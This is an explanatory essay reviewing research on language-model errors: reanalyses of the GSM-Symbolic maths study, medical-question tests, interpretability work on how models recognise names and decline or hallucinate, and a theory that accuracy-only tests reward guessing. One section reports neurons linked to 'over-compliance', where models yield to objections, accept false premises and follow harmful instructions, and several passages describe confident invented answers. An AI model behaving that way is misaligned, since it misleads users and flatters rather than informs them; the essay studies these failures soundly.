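Mirzadeh and colleagues concluded that the models don't reason formally but try to replicate steps from their training data. The published examples support this to varying degrees. In one, the task is to work out what Liam should pay "now" for school supplies, with the added detail that prices were 10% lower last year. The answer is $291, but o1-preview took off 10% and answered $261.90, although the wording makes clear which prices apply. In another, the task is to find how much more 10 loaves cost than 10 muffins "if we plan to donate" some of them. Both o1 models subtracted the donated items. This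 is wrong, but a reader could easily wonder why the question includes the donation.

The researchers also added eight solved problems containing irrelevant clauses to the prompt, to show the models that such clauses should be ignored. Llama 3 8B did no better, and Phi-3 did slightly worse. If these models had been trying to make sense of an oddly worded question, the examples should have helped.

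### Memorised questions and larger numbers

The much smaller drop from new names and numbers may have a different cause. GSM8K has been public since 2021, and Mirzadeh and colleagues suggest that some of its test questions ended up in the models' training data, which is known as contamination.

A small drop can hide a lot of contamination. Suppose a model has memorised a share $c$ of the test questions and solves a share $a$ of all others. It then scores $c + (1-c)a$ on the published test and $a$ on new versions, which is a drop of

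$$c\,(1-a)$$

Phi-3.5-mini scored 88.0% on the original questions and 82.1% on the new ones. If memorisation were the only cause of the drop, the model would have memorised about a third of the original questions ($0.059 / 0.179 = 0.33$). The drop is only 5.9 points because the model would have solved most of the memorised questions anyway.

But the new questions also often contain larger numbers, as Ivanova, Ilievski and Konstantinov (2025) point out in *Towards more rigorous evaluations of language models*. In Mirzadeh and colleagues' example template, the original question has 62 toys, while the new versions have between 100 and 500. Ivanova and colleagues measured how often two models make mistakes in additions of different lengths. They estimated that the larger numbers in this template would lower Phi-3.5-mini's score by 4.5 points through arithmetic errors alone, but Llama 3 8B's by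 only 0.8. This is just one template, but for Phi-3.5-mini the estimate is close to the whole drop of 5.9 points.

They also argued that Mirzadeh and colleagues put too much weight on the variation in scores between the 50 sets of new questions. A model that gets each question right with probability $p$ will score differently from one set of 100 to the next, with a standard deviation of $\sqrt{100\,p\,(1-p)}$. For GPT-4o, with $p$ at about 0.95, this is 2.2, so chance alone could produce scores from 91 to 99. GPT-4o's actual scores ranged from about 91 to 98.

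Mirzadeh and colleagues replied that this is the wrong standard. They argued that someone who understands a problem should solve it every time if only the names change, so results should hardly vary. Gemma 2 9B didn't meet this standard, even on questions it had solved in their original form. Their argument is fair for changed names, but it doesn't cover changed numbers, which can cause arithmetic errors. They also assume that people would almost never make mistakes, but they didn't test any people. They accept that the drops would not be statistically significant under their critics' assumptions.

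The most thorough reanalysis is by Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026), in *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*. They ran 20 of the open models again and used a statistical model that allows some templates to be harder than others. Only 8 of the 20 showed a significant difference between the original and the new questions. They then measured the size of the numbers in each question by adding up their logarithms:

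$$\gamma = \sum_n \log_{10} n$$

$\gamma$ is the sum of the base-10 logarithms of the whole numbers written as digits in a question, so a question with 44 and 58 has $\gamma = 3.4$, and one with 440 and 580 has $\gamma = 5.4$. The difference was no longer significant for four of the eight models once $\gamma$ was accounted for.

The researchers also varied the format of the worked examples in the prompt, and the effects differed across the eight models. Phi-2's drop disappeared when it wrote a Python program instead of calculating the answer itself, which suggests that its problem was arithmetic. Gemma 2B's drop disappeared when it first listed the given quantities and the goal, so it may have had trouble keeping track of what each number referred to. Gemma 2 9B and Mathstral were the only models for which the researchers found no better explanation than learned patterns, and they couldn't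 rule out that these two were just very sensitive to the prompt's format.

These results undermine the claim that all the models depend on familiar names and numbers. The other 12 may still have had a small drop, because a hundred original questions are too few to detect one reliably. All 20 models are old and have fewer than 30 billion parameters.

### Clauses that might matter

Neither criticism explains the losses from irrelevant clauses. GPT-4o lost almost 32 points, far too many to be due to chance, and the clauses don't make the arithmetic harder. The main question is whether the clauses were really irrelevant.

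*Revisiting GSM-Symbolic*, a post on the forum LessWrong, tested this in March 2026 with GPT-4o, Claude Opus 4.6 and the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5. Apple had not released the questions with irrelevant clauses, so Claude Opus 4.6 wrote new clauses in the same style for 945 questions. Adding these clauses lowered accuracy by almost as much as in the original study.

GPT-5.5 then checked whether each clause could reasonably affect the answer, and judged only 117 of the 945 irrelevant. It accepted as irrelevant a clause stating that four of the boys are siblings of some of the girls, but rejected one stating that a review had changed three of a basketball player's baskets from three-pointers to two-pointers. A model that uses the information about the baskets is arguably right, even though the scoring counts it as wrong. On the 117 questions with irrelevant clauses, the three models lost between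 0 and 2 points, which is not a significant loss.

The result for GPT-4o is the most informative because the original study also tested that model. Newer and better training can't explain its small drop in score on the checked questions, so the choice of clauses must matter a great deal. The post concludes that the models reasonably treat any detail in a question as one the questioner wants them to use.

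That is probably right for many of the questions, but the check may also have made the test too easy. The most tempting clauses sound relevant, and GPT-5.5 may have removed them as ambiguous even when a careful reader would ignore them. Claude Opus kept 36% of the clauses when it did the checking, compared with 12% for GPT-5.5, and the two models agreed only weakly about which ones to keep. The losses were not significant with either model's selection, but people should do the checking before anyone treats the question as settled.

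### Medical questions with a misleading cue

Changed riddles have a close equivalent in medicine, where the stakes are higher. In *Pitfalls of Large Language Models in Medical Ethics Reasoning* (2025), Soffer, Sorin and colleagues tested models on familiar medical-ethics cases with small changes. Soffer said in a press release from the New York hospital group Mount Sinai that these "simple tweaks" had exposed blind spots that clinicians can't accept.

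In *Limitations of large language models in clinical problem-solving arising from inflexible reasoning*, Kim, Podlasek and colleagues (2025) give counts for a similar test. They wrote 100 multiple-choice questions meant to trigger the Einstellung effect, psychologists' term for sticking to a habitual solution when the situation calls for a different one. In one question, a patient takes a blood thinner, which medical texts often mention together with brain bleeds. But this patient has no brain, so a brain bleed is impossible.

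Five physicians averaged 66%. The best models, from around the end of 2024, were DeepSeek-R1 with 52%, DeepSeek-V3 and Gemini 1.5 Pro with 50% each, and o1 with 48%.

Following the familiar procedure sometimes led models to hallucinate. In one question about measuring blood pressure in an amputated limb, o1 chose to recheck the reading, which is normally good practice when a reading is doubtful. It claimed that special cuffs can measure blood pressure on the forehead, but no such cuffs exist. DeepSeek-R1 made the same mistake.

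To help rule out other explanations, Kim and colleagues kept a question only if at least two of three physicians on a panel thought a medical graduate could reasonably answer it. This makes missing knowledge a less likely cause of the errors. They also looked separately at the 20 questions that most of the five physicians who took the test got wrong. Those five averaged 36% on these questions and 73% on the other 80. DeepSeek-R1 averaged 51% on the 20, which implies about 52% on the rest. The questions that were hard for people were evidently not much harder for the model, so general difficulty doesn't explain its errors well.

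However, the study has no minimal pairs. To show that the misleading cue causes the error, the researchers would need a second version of each question in which the cue points to the right answer. About half of the questions also include an option to seek more information, so a model could lose points only because it tends to commit to a diagnosis or treatment.

### None of the other answers

Bedi, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Fidelity of Medical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, tested six models on matched versions of medical questions. They took 100 multiple-choice questions from MedQA, a standard medical test, and replaced the correct option in each with "None of the other answers". A clinician confirmed that this was now the right choice for 68 of them. The models answered both versions, writing out their reasoning.

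| Model | Correct, original | Correct, changed | Questions lost | Drop in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 63 of 68 | 57 of 68 | 6 | 8.8 |
| o3-mini | 65 of 68 | 54 of 68 | 11 | 16.2 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 2.0 Flash and GPT-4o | 58 to 63 of 68 | 33 to 42 of 68 | 18 to 25 | 26.5 to 36.8 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 55 of 68 | 29 of 68 | 26 | 38.2 |

The three models in the third row lost 18, 23 and 25 questions, but which model lost how many differs between the paper's text and its table.

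The changed question is harder than the original, although Bedi and colleagues argue that a model that reasons should do equally well on both because the medicine is the same. A model can answer the original by seeing that the right option is better than the others, but to answer the changed version it has to be confident that every remaining option is wrong. If three wrong options remain and the model correctly rejects each with a probability of 0.9, independently of the others, it rejects all three only 73% of the time ($0.9^3$). Accuracy could then drop from 93% to 73% without any pattern matching.

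Exam questions also often ask for the best next step, so the second-best option can seem good enough once the best one is removed. A model may also have learned that "none of the above" is rarely the right answer, which would still be a shortcut, but one about exams rather than medicine.

The study had no human participants, so it can't show how much people's accuracy would also drop. Another useful comparison would add "None of the other answers" to the options while leaving the correct one in place. If a model tends to avoid this option whatever the question, its accuracy should hardly change. Asking the same questions without any options would show whether the model can work out the answer when it can't recognise it in a list.

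### Telling the explanations apart

All four explanations predict lower scores on changed problems, but they differ on which changes should lower scores and whether people should be affected too.

| Explanation | Prediction | Control |
|---|---|---|
| The model has memorised the test | It does better on published questions than on new ones that are equally hard | Change only the names, or write new questions with numbers of the same size |
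| The model charitably assumes that an odd detail matters or is a slip | It goes wrong mainly where a sensible person might do the same | Have people check the questions, and tell the model that the wording is intentional |
| The changed question is harder | People do worse on it too | Give both versions to people |
| The model depends on the problem's familiar form | It gives the answer that fits the familiar version, even when the change is unmistakable | Make the same change to a famous problem and an unknown one |

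Memorisation and larger numbers probably account for much of the small drop on new versions of school maths problems, in proportions that vary by model. Charitable interpretation seems to explain most of what remains of the irrelevant-clause effect in the models tested in 2026. It explains less of what older models did, given their mistakes about Maria's soap and Liam's school supplies. The best evidence that models depend on familiar form is the medical test by Kim and colleagues, because people did better on the same questions and the change was often impossible to miss. But the models in that test are about two years old, and school problems are no longer much of a challenge for systems that now prove open conjectures.

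None of these studies combined all the controls. A better test of the surgeon riddle would pair the changed version with an equally simple, unpublished story and include a note in both prompts that the wording is intentional. A model that names the wrong parent only in the changed riddle would be answering from the riddle's form. If it makes the same mistake in both, the riddle's fame isn't the cause.

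## Mistaking a familiar name for knowledge

A chatbot should abstain when it lacks a fact, so it needs some way to tell which questions it can answer. One cue is whether it recognises the name in the question. This heuristic is useful because models usually learn more about names that appear often in their training text. But a familiar name can mislead a model into answering when it lacks the particular fact.

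### How Claude 3.5 Haiku declines to answer

Lindsey and colleagues traced this process in the same study that examined how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. They gave the model only the start of a sentence with an invented name, "Michael Batkin plays the sport of", and it continued with "Pickleball". Pretraining favours naming a sport because such sentences nearly always continue with one. But when the researchers asked about Batkin's sport in a chat, the model apologised and said it could find no record of him, because its later training had taught it to decline.

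In the chat, features related to sport push the model towards naming a sport, but a group of "can't answer" features pushes it more strongly towards an apology. The "can't answer" features are on by default because features that respond to any conversation between a user and an assistant activate them. Features for unfamiliar names, which seem to come on whenever a name appears, activate them further.

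When a question is about Michael Jordan, features specific to him activate more general features for known entities and known answers. These suppress the "can't answer" features, which are active by default, so the model can answer "basketball".

The researchers tested this account by changing the features' activity. When they activated the known-answer features in the question about Batkin, the model named a seemingly random sport, in one case chess. When they suppressed those features in the question about Jordan, the model sometimes replied with words such as "Hypothetical" or "Underspecified".

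### The paper Karpathy didn't write

Claude also made this kind of error without any intervention. When asked for a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher, it named "ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks", a famous paper in his field that he did not co-write. Claude declined to name a paper by Josh Batson, a less famous researcher who co-wrote the Anthropic study.

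For Batson, the known-answer features were inactive. Activating them made the model invent an answer, and stronger activation increased the effect. For Karpathy, several of the features that had responded to Jordan were active, but more weakly. When the researchers suppressed them substantially, the "can't answer" features became more active and the model eventually declined to answer.

Recognising Karpathy's name therefore helped to produce the false answer, with familiarity serving as a shortcut for checking whether the model knew the answer. The researchers labelled these features "known answer", but this case shows that they can be active when the model doesn't have the answer. Once the model was going to name a paper, a famous one on deep learning was a plausible guess for a deep-learning researcher. The example doesn't show whether Claude had stored the title of a paper that Karpathy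 did write.

Lindsey and colleagues report that they had to change the features far beyond their normal activity to get interesting effects. Activating the unfamiliar-name features also failed to make the model decline the question about Jordan, which contradicted their account. They conclude that they have found only part of the mechanism. Such strong interventions show that these features can control the reply, but are weaker evidence that they normally do. The features' normal activity also differed between the famous and the obscure names, which supports the account, but four names are too few to show how often this happens.

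### Known and unknown names in open models

The Anthropic study built on *Do I Know This Entity?* (Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues, 2025), which used far more names. Ferrando and colleagues studied Google's Gemma 2 2B and 9B and repeated the work on Llama 3.1 8B. They asked each model for facts about basketball players, films, cities and songs. They counted a name as known if the model got at least two facts right and as unknown if it got all of them wrong, and dropped the rest. These labels are imperfect, since a model can guess a fact correctly about a name it doesn't know.

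To find features, the researchers used sparse autoencoders, separate networks that learn to rewrite a model's activity as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary:

$$x \approx b + \sum_j a_j d_j$$

Here $x$ is the model's activity at the last token of the name, $b$ is a constant, each $d_j$ is a direction and $a_j$ is how active it is. Training penalises the number of active directions, so most $a_j$ are zero and the remaining ones are easier to interpret. The researchers then scored each direction by how well it separated the two groups of names:

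$$s_j = f_j^{\text{known}} - f_j^{\text{unknown}}$$

where $f_j$ is the share of names on which the direction is active. A direction active on 90% of known names and 10% of unknown ones would score 0.8. To find signals that weren't specific to films or cities, they chose the directions whose lowest score across the four types was highest. They also excluded directions that were active on more than 2% of random tokens.

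The best directions were in the middle layers. In Gemma 2 2B, one was active on "Michael Jordan" and "12 Angry Men", and another on "Michael Joordan" and "20 Angry Men". The researchers also tested the directions on the titles of 283 songs released after the models' training data ended. As expected, the directions for unknown names were active more often on these titles, and the directions for known names were active less often.

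They then steered the chat version of Gemma 2 2B by adding a direction to its activity:

$$x_{\text{new}} = x + \alpha d$$

Adding the unknown-name direction made the model decline to answer almost all of 100 questions about unknown names. It also made the model decline to say where LeBron James was born. Adding the known-name direction made refusals only slightly less common, but it could produce hallucinations. When asked about Wilson Brown, an invented player, the steered model described him as a baseball player born on August 1, 1994.

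The added vectors were about twice as large as the model's normal activity, so this evidence has the same weakness as Anthropic's. In a second test, which avoids this problem, the researchers edited the weights so that no part of the model could write to the unknown-name direction, and the model refused much less often. Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B showed similar but weaker effects.

The autoencoders learned their directions from the base version of Gemma, before Google trained it for chat and taught it to decline such questions. The same directions still controlled whether the chat model declined. Ferrando and colleagues conclude that chat training reused an existing mechanism for recognising names. This would also explain Claude's two responses to Batkin, if the base model already represents the name as unfamiliar but only the chat model has learned to decline because of it.

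The same directions affect how the model retrieves facts. Some attention heads move facts from the name to the end of the prompt, and these heads attend more to known names than to unknown ones. Adding the unknown-name direction reduced this attention even for known names. A model that wrongly treats a name as unfamiliar might therefore fail to retrieve a fact it has learned.

Name recognition is only a rough guide to whether an answer is right. Ferrando and colleagues also looked for a direction that separates correct answers from errors when the model doesn't decline to answer. The best direction they found in an older 2B Gemma chat model was most active on text about undisclosed or unknown information. It had an AUROC of 0.73. The AUROC is the probability that a detector gives a randomly chosen error a higher score than a randomly chosen correct answer, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

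### Recall without truth

Researchers disagree about how strong such signals are. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know?* (Yin, Sun and colleagues, 2023) found that 20 models had some ability to recognise unanswerable questions, though much less than people. In *Do Large Language Models Know How Much They Know?* (2025), models had to list every diary entry they had learned for a given person. Large enough models tended to recall the right number of entries.

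*Large Language Models Do NOT Really Know What They Don't Know* (Cheang, Chan and colleagues, October 2025) argues that a model's activity reflects whether it is recalling something, not whether the answer is true. The researchers had Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B complete 12,293 factual sentences such as "Barack Obama was born in the city of". For every wrong answer, they stopped attention from carrying information out of the subject's name and measured how much the model's probabilities changed. They called the error associated if the change was larger than the average for correct answers, and unassociated otherwise.

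Giving Chicago as Obama's birthplace is an associated error, because the model relies on a real link between Obama and the city. (The paper's example of a correct answer using this link is that Obama studied in Chicago, but he taught there.) Giving Portland as the birthplace of Brenda Johnston, who is little known, is an unassociated error, because the model is guessing a plausible city. Claude's answer about Karpathy also looks like an associated error.

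The researchers estimated each subject's popularity from views of its Wikipedia page. The results for Llama 3 8B show that familiarity is a useful cue but fails in some cases.

| Subjects | Correct | Associated error | Unassociated error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Least popular third of the scale | 5% | 1% | 94% |
| Most popular third of the scale | 52% | 14% | 34% |

A model that answered questions only about the most popular subjects would be right about ten times as often as it would be on the least popular ones, but it would still be wrong almost half the time. Associated errors would make up 29% of its mistakes (14 out of 48), compared with about 1% for obscure subjects.

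Cheang and colleagues then trained detectors to separate each kind of error from correct answers. The table gives their AUROC for Llama 3 8B.

| What the detector uses | Associated errors | Unassociated errors |
|---|---|---|
| Activity at the last token of the prompt | 0.69 | 0.93 |
| Activity at the subject's name | 0.65 | 0.91 |
| Attention to the subject's name | 0.58 | 0.92 |
| Probability of the answer | 0.49 | 0.86 |
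| Popularity of the subject | 0.48 | 0.87 |

The answer's probability did not help detect associated errors, because the model gave them as high a probability as correct answers. Mistral 7B showed the same pattern.

Teaching the model to abstain ran into the same difficulty. The researchers trained Llama 3 8B to decline 1,000 questions on which it had made unassociated errors and to keep its answers to 1,000 that it had got right. On new questions, it declined 82% of those that had led to unassociated errors but only 28% of those that had led to associated ones, about the same as the 29.5% it declined of those it had previously answered correctly. When the researchers trained it on associated errors instead, it still declined only 33% of the questions that had led to them.

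This similarity is partly a result of the method. Cheang and colleagues defined associated errors by their strong dependence on the subject's name, so it isn't surprising that attention to the name looks the same for these errors as for correct answers. They acknowledge this. They also disrupted the model's activity at the name and at the end of the prompt, and this had similarly large effects on correct answers and associated errors. That result is better evidence that both come from the same process.

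*Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?*, the revised version of the paper, softens the original conclusion and claims only that internal states "mainly" reflect recall. This fits the results better, because an AUROC of 0.69 is well above chance. The model's activity contains some information about whether an associated answer is true, but too little to warn reliably of a false one.

### Distance from a stored fact

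Liang, Miikkulainen and Fiete seem to reach the opposite conclusion in *Attractor Geometry of Transformer Memory* (May 2026). They argue that a model's internal activity reliably shows whether it has learned a fact, but that this information is lost in the final step, when the activity is turned into logits. To know exactly what a model had learned, they trained Qwen2.5-3B to memorise five-digit codes for 1,600 made-up identifiers, then asked it about identifiers it had never seen. The original model had declined to answer such questions, but the retrained one confidently invented codes.

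For each identifier $i$ that the model had learned, the researchers averaged its final-layer activity over several wordings of the question to get a centre $m_i$. The geometric margin of a new question is the distance from the model's activity $h(x)$ to the nearest centre:

$$\delta(x) = \min_i \lVert h(x) - m_i \rVert$$

The margin was below 32 for learned identifiers and above 104 for hallucinations, so any threshold between these values separated the two perfectly. The usual alternative is entropy, which measures how widely the model spreads its probability over possible next tokens. In about 13% of the hallucinations, the model put nearly all its probability on one digit, so there was almost no entropy. A detector using entropy would also have had to reject 99.5% of the correct answers to catch every hallucination.

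Recalled and unseen identifiers are easier to separate in the code test than they would be in practice. The researchers computed the centres from the same identifiers that the model later recalled correctly, so each correct answer had a centre nearby and each unseen identifier had none. A detector could do well by recognising which questions were on the list. The more relevant test used 196 ordinary factual questions and a model without the extra training. In that test, the margin had an AUROC of 1.000, compared with 0.622 for entropy. On TruthfulQA, a collection of questions that invite common misconceptions, the margin's AUROC was lower, at 0.858. Liang and colleagues acknowledge that the margin works less well on adversarial reasoning questions, and that nobody yet has a practical way to compute centres for everything a deployed model knows.

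The two papers conflict less than their conclusions suggest. A model has no stored code for an unseen identifier, so inventing a code resembles an unassociated error, which Cheang and colleagues could also detect well. Liang and colleagues also tested cases where the model had memorised a code but the prompt gave a different one. The model often got the code wrong even though its activity was usually closest to the centre for the right identifier. The AUROC of the margin and similar measures fell below 0.75, close to the 0.69 for associated errors. Both sets of results suggest that a model's activity is a much better indicator of whether it has something stored about a subject than of whether its answer is right.

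Liang and colleagues also found that larger models make fewer errors but are more often certain when they do. If $\bar\Delta$ is the average gap between the two highest logits on wrong answers, the share of hallucinations with almost no entropy is roughly

$$C = e^{-c/\bar\Delta}$$

with $c$ at about 5.9. A gap of 3 gives 14%, and a gap of 12 gives 61%. Across 12 models, wrong answers given with near-certainty rose from less than 0.5% of all answers in models with under a billion parameters to about 18% at 14 billion. An unusually confident answer is therefore not a safe sign that a larger model knows the fact.

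### Hallucination neurons

In *H-Neurons* (December 2025), Gao, Chen and colleagues at Tsinghua University looked for the source of hallucinations in single neurons. They asked six models with 4 to 70 billion parameters the same trivia questions ten times each. For each model, they kept 1,000 questions it always got right and 1,000 it always got wrong without declining. They measured how much each neuron contributed to its layer's output while the model was writing the answer. They then trained a linear classifier on these measurements to tell right answers from wrong ones, with a penalty that reduced most neurons' weights to zero. They called the neurons that pointed towards a wrong answer, fewer than 0.1% of the total, "H-Neurons".

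The table compares classifiers that use these neurons with classifiers that use the same number of randomly chosen neurons. Guessing would be right about half the time.

| Model | Trivia, H-Neurons | Trivia, random | Invented things, H-Neurons | Invented things, random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 82.7% | 68.4% | 96.7% | 69.6% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 83.6% | 65.2% | 95.9% | 58.2% |
| Mistral 7B | 78.4% | 61.7% | 91.1% | 80.9% |
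| Llama 3.1 8B | 70.1% | 56.1% | 43.1% | 50.6% |

The questions about invented things asked, for instance, who makes a medicine that doesn't exist. Classifiers trained on ordinary trivia usually detected hallucinated answers to these questions too, but the one for Llama 3.1 8B did worse than chance.

Making the H-Neurons more active generally made the models more likely to accept false premises, believe misleading passages, give in to objections and follow harmful instructions. Gao and colleagues conclude that the neurons encode "over-compliance", a general tendency to give users what they ask for. They think the neurons originate in pretraining, because the classifiers also worked on the models' base versions. This agrees with the finding that Gemma's signals for known and unknown names exist before chat training.

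A stricter test in September 2026 supported the prediction but weakened the claim about particular neurons. *Hallucination Neurons and Where to Find Them* (Cavus, Sabu et al., 2026) repeated the search on Gemma 3 4B and its medical version, MedGemma 4B. Between two and nine of the 348,160 neurons were enough to predict wrong answers, with an AUROC from 0.61 to 0.97 depending on the model and questions. But 19 of the 22 neurons selected in Gemma were strongly correlated with neurons that the classifier had left out. No neuron was selected for all three sets of questions. The classifier had apparently picked a few of the many neurons that carry the same signal.

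Switching off the nine neurons selected using trivia questions lowered Gemma's accuracy from 49.6% to 47.2%. Cavus and colleagues count this as a small causal effect, but if the neurons caused hallucinations, switching them off would be expected to raise accuracy. Their grading counted refusals as wrong, so the drop may partly reflect the model declining to answer questions it could have answered correctly. The neurons are better evidence that hallucinations can be detected inside the model than that a few neurons produce them.

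### Associations that override the context

An association can also lead a model to ignore information in the prompt. *Distributional Semantics Tracing* (Bhatia, Sripada and colleagues, 2025) studied this with minimal pairs built around ambiguous words, such as "bank", which can mean the side of a river or a financial institution depending on the context.

At each layer, the researchers compared the model's activity at the answer position with its vocabulary and listed the words that matched best. In one example with Qwen3-0.6B, the word "river" made clear which kind of bank was meant. The best matches were related to rivers at first but to finance in later layers, and the model gave the answer that fit the wrong meaning. In another example, a forest setting called for the tree meaning of "trunk", but words related to cars displaced it.

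To find which parts of the prompt supported each word, the researchers replaced single tokens and measured how much that word's probability fell. They also found that a score for how well the activity matched the context strongly predicted errors. An earlier version of the paper includes a case closer to Karpathy's, in which the name "Elon Ganor" led a model to answer with a more famous but wrong entity.

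Bhatia and colleagues think the model's activity drifts towards words that often occurred together in training. The layer-by-layer lists are consistent with this, but they mostly show the wrong answer forming. To test whether training associations cause the drift, researchers could train otherwise identical models on texts in which "bank" appears with rivers more or less often. In the earlier version, Bhatia and colleagues attributed the errors to a fast associative pathway overriding a slower contextual one, but acknowledged that they hadn't isolated the two pathways.

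### From small models to current ones

The evidence is most detailed for models that are small or no longer current. The bank and trunk experiments used models with 135 million to about a billion parameters. Ferrando and colleagues controlled refusals in models with 2 to 9 billion parameters, and Cheang and colleagues studied models with 7 and 8 billion. The H-Neurons study shows that hallucinations are also detectable in a 70-billion-parameter model. Only the work on Claude 3.5 Haiku, which Anthropic released in October 2024, traces the mechanism in a commercial chatbot.

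None of these studies covers the leading models of late 2026. Those models can write out what they recall about a person before answering, which gives them more information than the name alone. Many can also search the web, so they don't need to recall the titles of Karpathy's papers, but a familiar name could still lead them to skip a search they need.

People without access to a model's internals can test this by asking it for equally obscure facts about famous and little-known people, choosing questions that it gets wrong when it has to guess. If the model mistakes a familiar name for knowledge, it should answer more often, rather than abstain, when the person is famous.

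## Guessing facts instead of admitting ignorance

A model can also invent an answer when nothing in the question misleads it. In November 2025, researchers asked three chatbots "What does PGGB stand for?" ChatGPT offered "Polynomial Gaussian Gradient Bandwidth" as one of the most common meanings, and DeepSeek answered "Perfect Guard Group Buy". Claude named a "Privately Held Global Growth and Income Fund", whose initials don't match. One correct answer is the Production Guild of Great Britain. None of the chatbots searched the web, asked for context or admitted it didn't know.

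*Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, published online in *Nature*, April 2026) offers an explanation for guessing that doesn't require a faulty shortcut. It develops a 2025 preprint by the same four researchers, *Why Language Models Hallucinate*. According to the paper, pretraining makes some false statements statistically unavoidable, even if the training text contains no errors, and developers then reward guessing by choosing and tuning models with tests that give no credit for "I don't know".

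### Generating statements and judging them

Kalai and colleagues show mathematically that a pretrained model can't be good at generating valid statements if its probabilities are a poor guide for judging whether a given statement is valid.

Let $V$ be the set of valid statements, including abstentions such as "I don't know", and $E$ the set of plausible but false ones. The training text follows a distribution $p$ over valid statements only, and the trained model generates statements with probabilities $\hat p$. Its error rate, $\mathrm{err}$, is the total probability it gives to false statements.

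Anyone who knows these probabilities can use the model as a judge. The rule is to accept a statement $x$ as valid if $\hat p(x) > 1/|E|$ and to reject it otherwise, where $|E|$ is the number of false statements. The test for this judge is a mixture, half of it valid statements from the training distribution and half of it false statements picked at random. If $\mathrm{err}_{\mathrm{iiv}}$ is the share the judge gets wrong ("iiv" stands for "is it valid"), Theorem 1 is

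$$\mathrm{err} \ \ge\ 2\,\mathrm{err}_{\mathrm{iiv}} - \frac{|V|}{|E|} - \delta$$

In words, the model generates false statements at least twice as often as the judge makes mistakes, minus two corrections. The first correction is small when there are far more ways to be wrong than right. The second, $\delta$, measures how badly calibrated the model is. A weather forecaster is calibrated if it rains on 30% of the days with a forecast of 30%. Here the requirement is weaker. If $T$ is the set of statements the judge accepts, then

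$$\delta = |\hat p(T) - p(T)|$$

so the model only needs to give this set the same total probability as the training text does.

The factor of two comes from the two kinds of mistake the judge can make. The judge accepts a false statement when the model gives it a probability above $1/|E|$, which is more than twice the statement's share of the test. The case where the judge rejects valid statements depends on calibration. A calibrated model gives the rejected statements the same total probability as the training text does. The training text gives all of that probability to valid statements, but the model gives each of those very little, so most of the probability must go to false ones.

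A single birthday shows how tight the result can be. Suppose every training text that gives a certain person's birthday gives the right one, but the model has learned nothing about it and treats all 365 dates as equally likely. Each date has a probability of 1/365, just below the threshold of 1/364, so the judge rejects them all. It is right about every false date and wrong about the true one, which makes up half the test. There is no calibration error because the judge accepts nothing. The theorem therefore gives

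$$\mathrm{err} \ \ge\ 2 \times \tfrac12 - \tfrac{1}{364} - 0 = 99.7\%$$

and the model's actual error rate is 364/365, which is also 99.7%.

The model could avoid every error by always answering "I don't know". If the training texts always give a date, this makes $\delta$ equal to 1 and the bound negative, so the theorem doesn't rule out making no errors. Pretraining pushes models away from this solution because it lowers the loss by matching the training text. Kalai and colleagues show that whenever $\delta$ isn't zero, scaling the probabilities of the accepted statements up or down would reduce the loss. A pretrained model should therefore abstain about as often as its training text does, whether or not it has learned the answer.

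### Facts that appear only once

Most birthdays appear somewhere in the training text but are not universally known. Kalai and colleagues estimate how often a model will get them wrong overall from the singleton rate, the share of training examples that state a fact found nowhere else in the data. If 20% of birthday facts are singletons, a pretrained model should hallucinate on at least about 20% of birthdays.

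The full version, Theorem 3, has some corrections. With $N$ training examples and at least $|E_c|$ possible wrong answers to each question, the following holds with a probability of at least 99%:

$$\mathrm{err} \ \ge\ \mathrm{sr} - \frac{2}{|E_c|} - \frac{35 + 6\ln N}{\sqrt N} - \delta$$

Say the training text states birthdays 100 million times, and 20 million of these statements are the only mention of that person's birthday. For a calibrated model, the minimum is then

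$$0.20 - 0.0055 - 0.0146 = 0.18$$

or 18%. With only a million statements and the same singleton rate, the third term grows to 0.118 and the guaranteed minimum is about 8%. The rule of thumb therefore needs a lot of data to be accurate. Kalai and colleagues also prove that some calibrated method makes hardly more errors than the singleton rate, so for large $N$ the estimate is close to the best achievable.

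The theorem applies even to a method that remembers every example perfectly, so it doesn't depend on models forgetting what they have read only once. Singletons matter because they indicate how much is missing from the data, an idea that goes back to Alan Turing. If 20 of a birdwatcher's 100 sightings were of species seen only once, the chance that the next bird belongs to a new species is roughly 20%. Similarly, if many people's birthdays appear only once in the training text, many other people's birthdays probably never appear. The model has to guess those, and a random guess has a 1 in 365 chance of being right.

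### Why the wrong answer reads well

The same argument explains why models rarely make mistakes in spelling or grammar. Spelling and grammar follow patterns that recur across the training text, so a model can learn them from some sentences and apply them to others. Capital cities follow no such pattern, but a model can memorize them because nearly all of them appear many times. A model can't reliably learn a birthday that appears once or never, because it has too few examples to memorize and other people's birthdays don't help to predict it.

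Kalai gives his own birthday as an example. A pretrained model has learned from many similar sentences that a date comes after "Adam Tauman Kalai was born on" and how people write dates. It can therefore complete the sentence in the right form but with the wrong date, and nothing in the wording shows that the date is a guess.

The singleton result rests on several idealised assumptions:

- The training text contains no false statements.
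- It consists of questions and answers, and users' questions follow the same distribution.
- Each fact can be written in only one way.
- The facts are random and unrelated, so learning one doesn't help with another.

Kalai and colleagues expect even more errors if the first three assumptions fail. If the fourth fails, there should be fewer, because many real facts are related (a person's name may suggest a nationality, for instance) and a model can then guess much better than chance. The 20% figure is therefore a result about an idealised set of birthdays, not a forecast for any particular chatbot. However, Kalai and colleagues cite follow-up experiments by Miao and Kearns that largely confirm the link between singletons, calibration and hallucinations.

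### Errors that more data would not fix

The singleton explanation doesn't fit published papers well. Authors, journals and databases usually mention a paper many times, so the theorem gives little reason to expect errors, yet models are notorious for inventing references. Kalai and colleagues attribute this to a second cause, the model's poor representation of the information. A neural network stores titles less reliably than a database built from the same text.

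The simplest example is an old kind of language model that predicts each word from the two before it. It has to complete "She lost it and was completely out of" with "her mind", and the same sentence about a man with "his mind". Both prompts end in "out of", so the model must treat them alike. Across the two, it gets at least half of its answers wrong, however much text it has been trained on. Predicting from two words is a heuristic, so the theory does cover heuristics, but under this second cause rather than the first, which covers missing birthdays.

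### Tests that reward a guess

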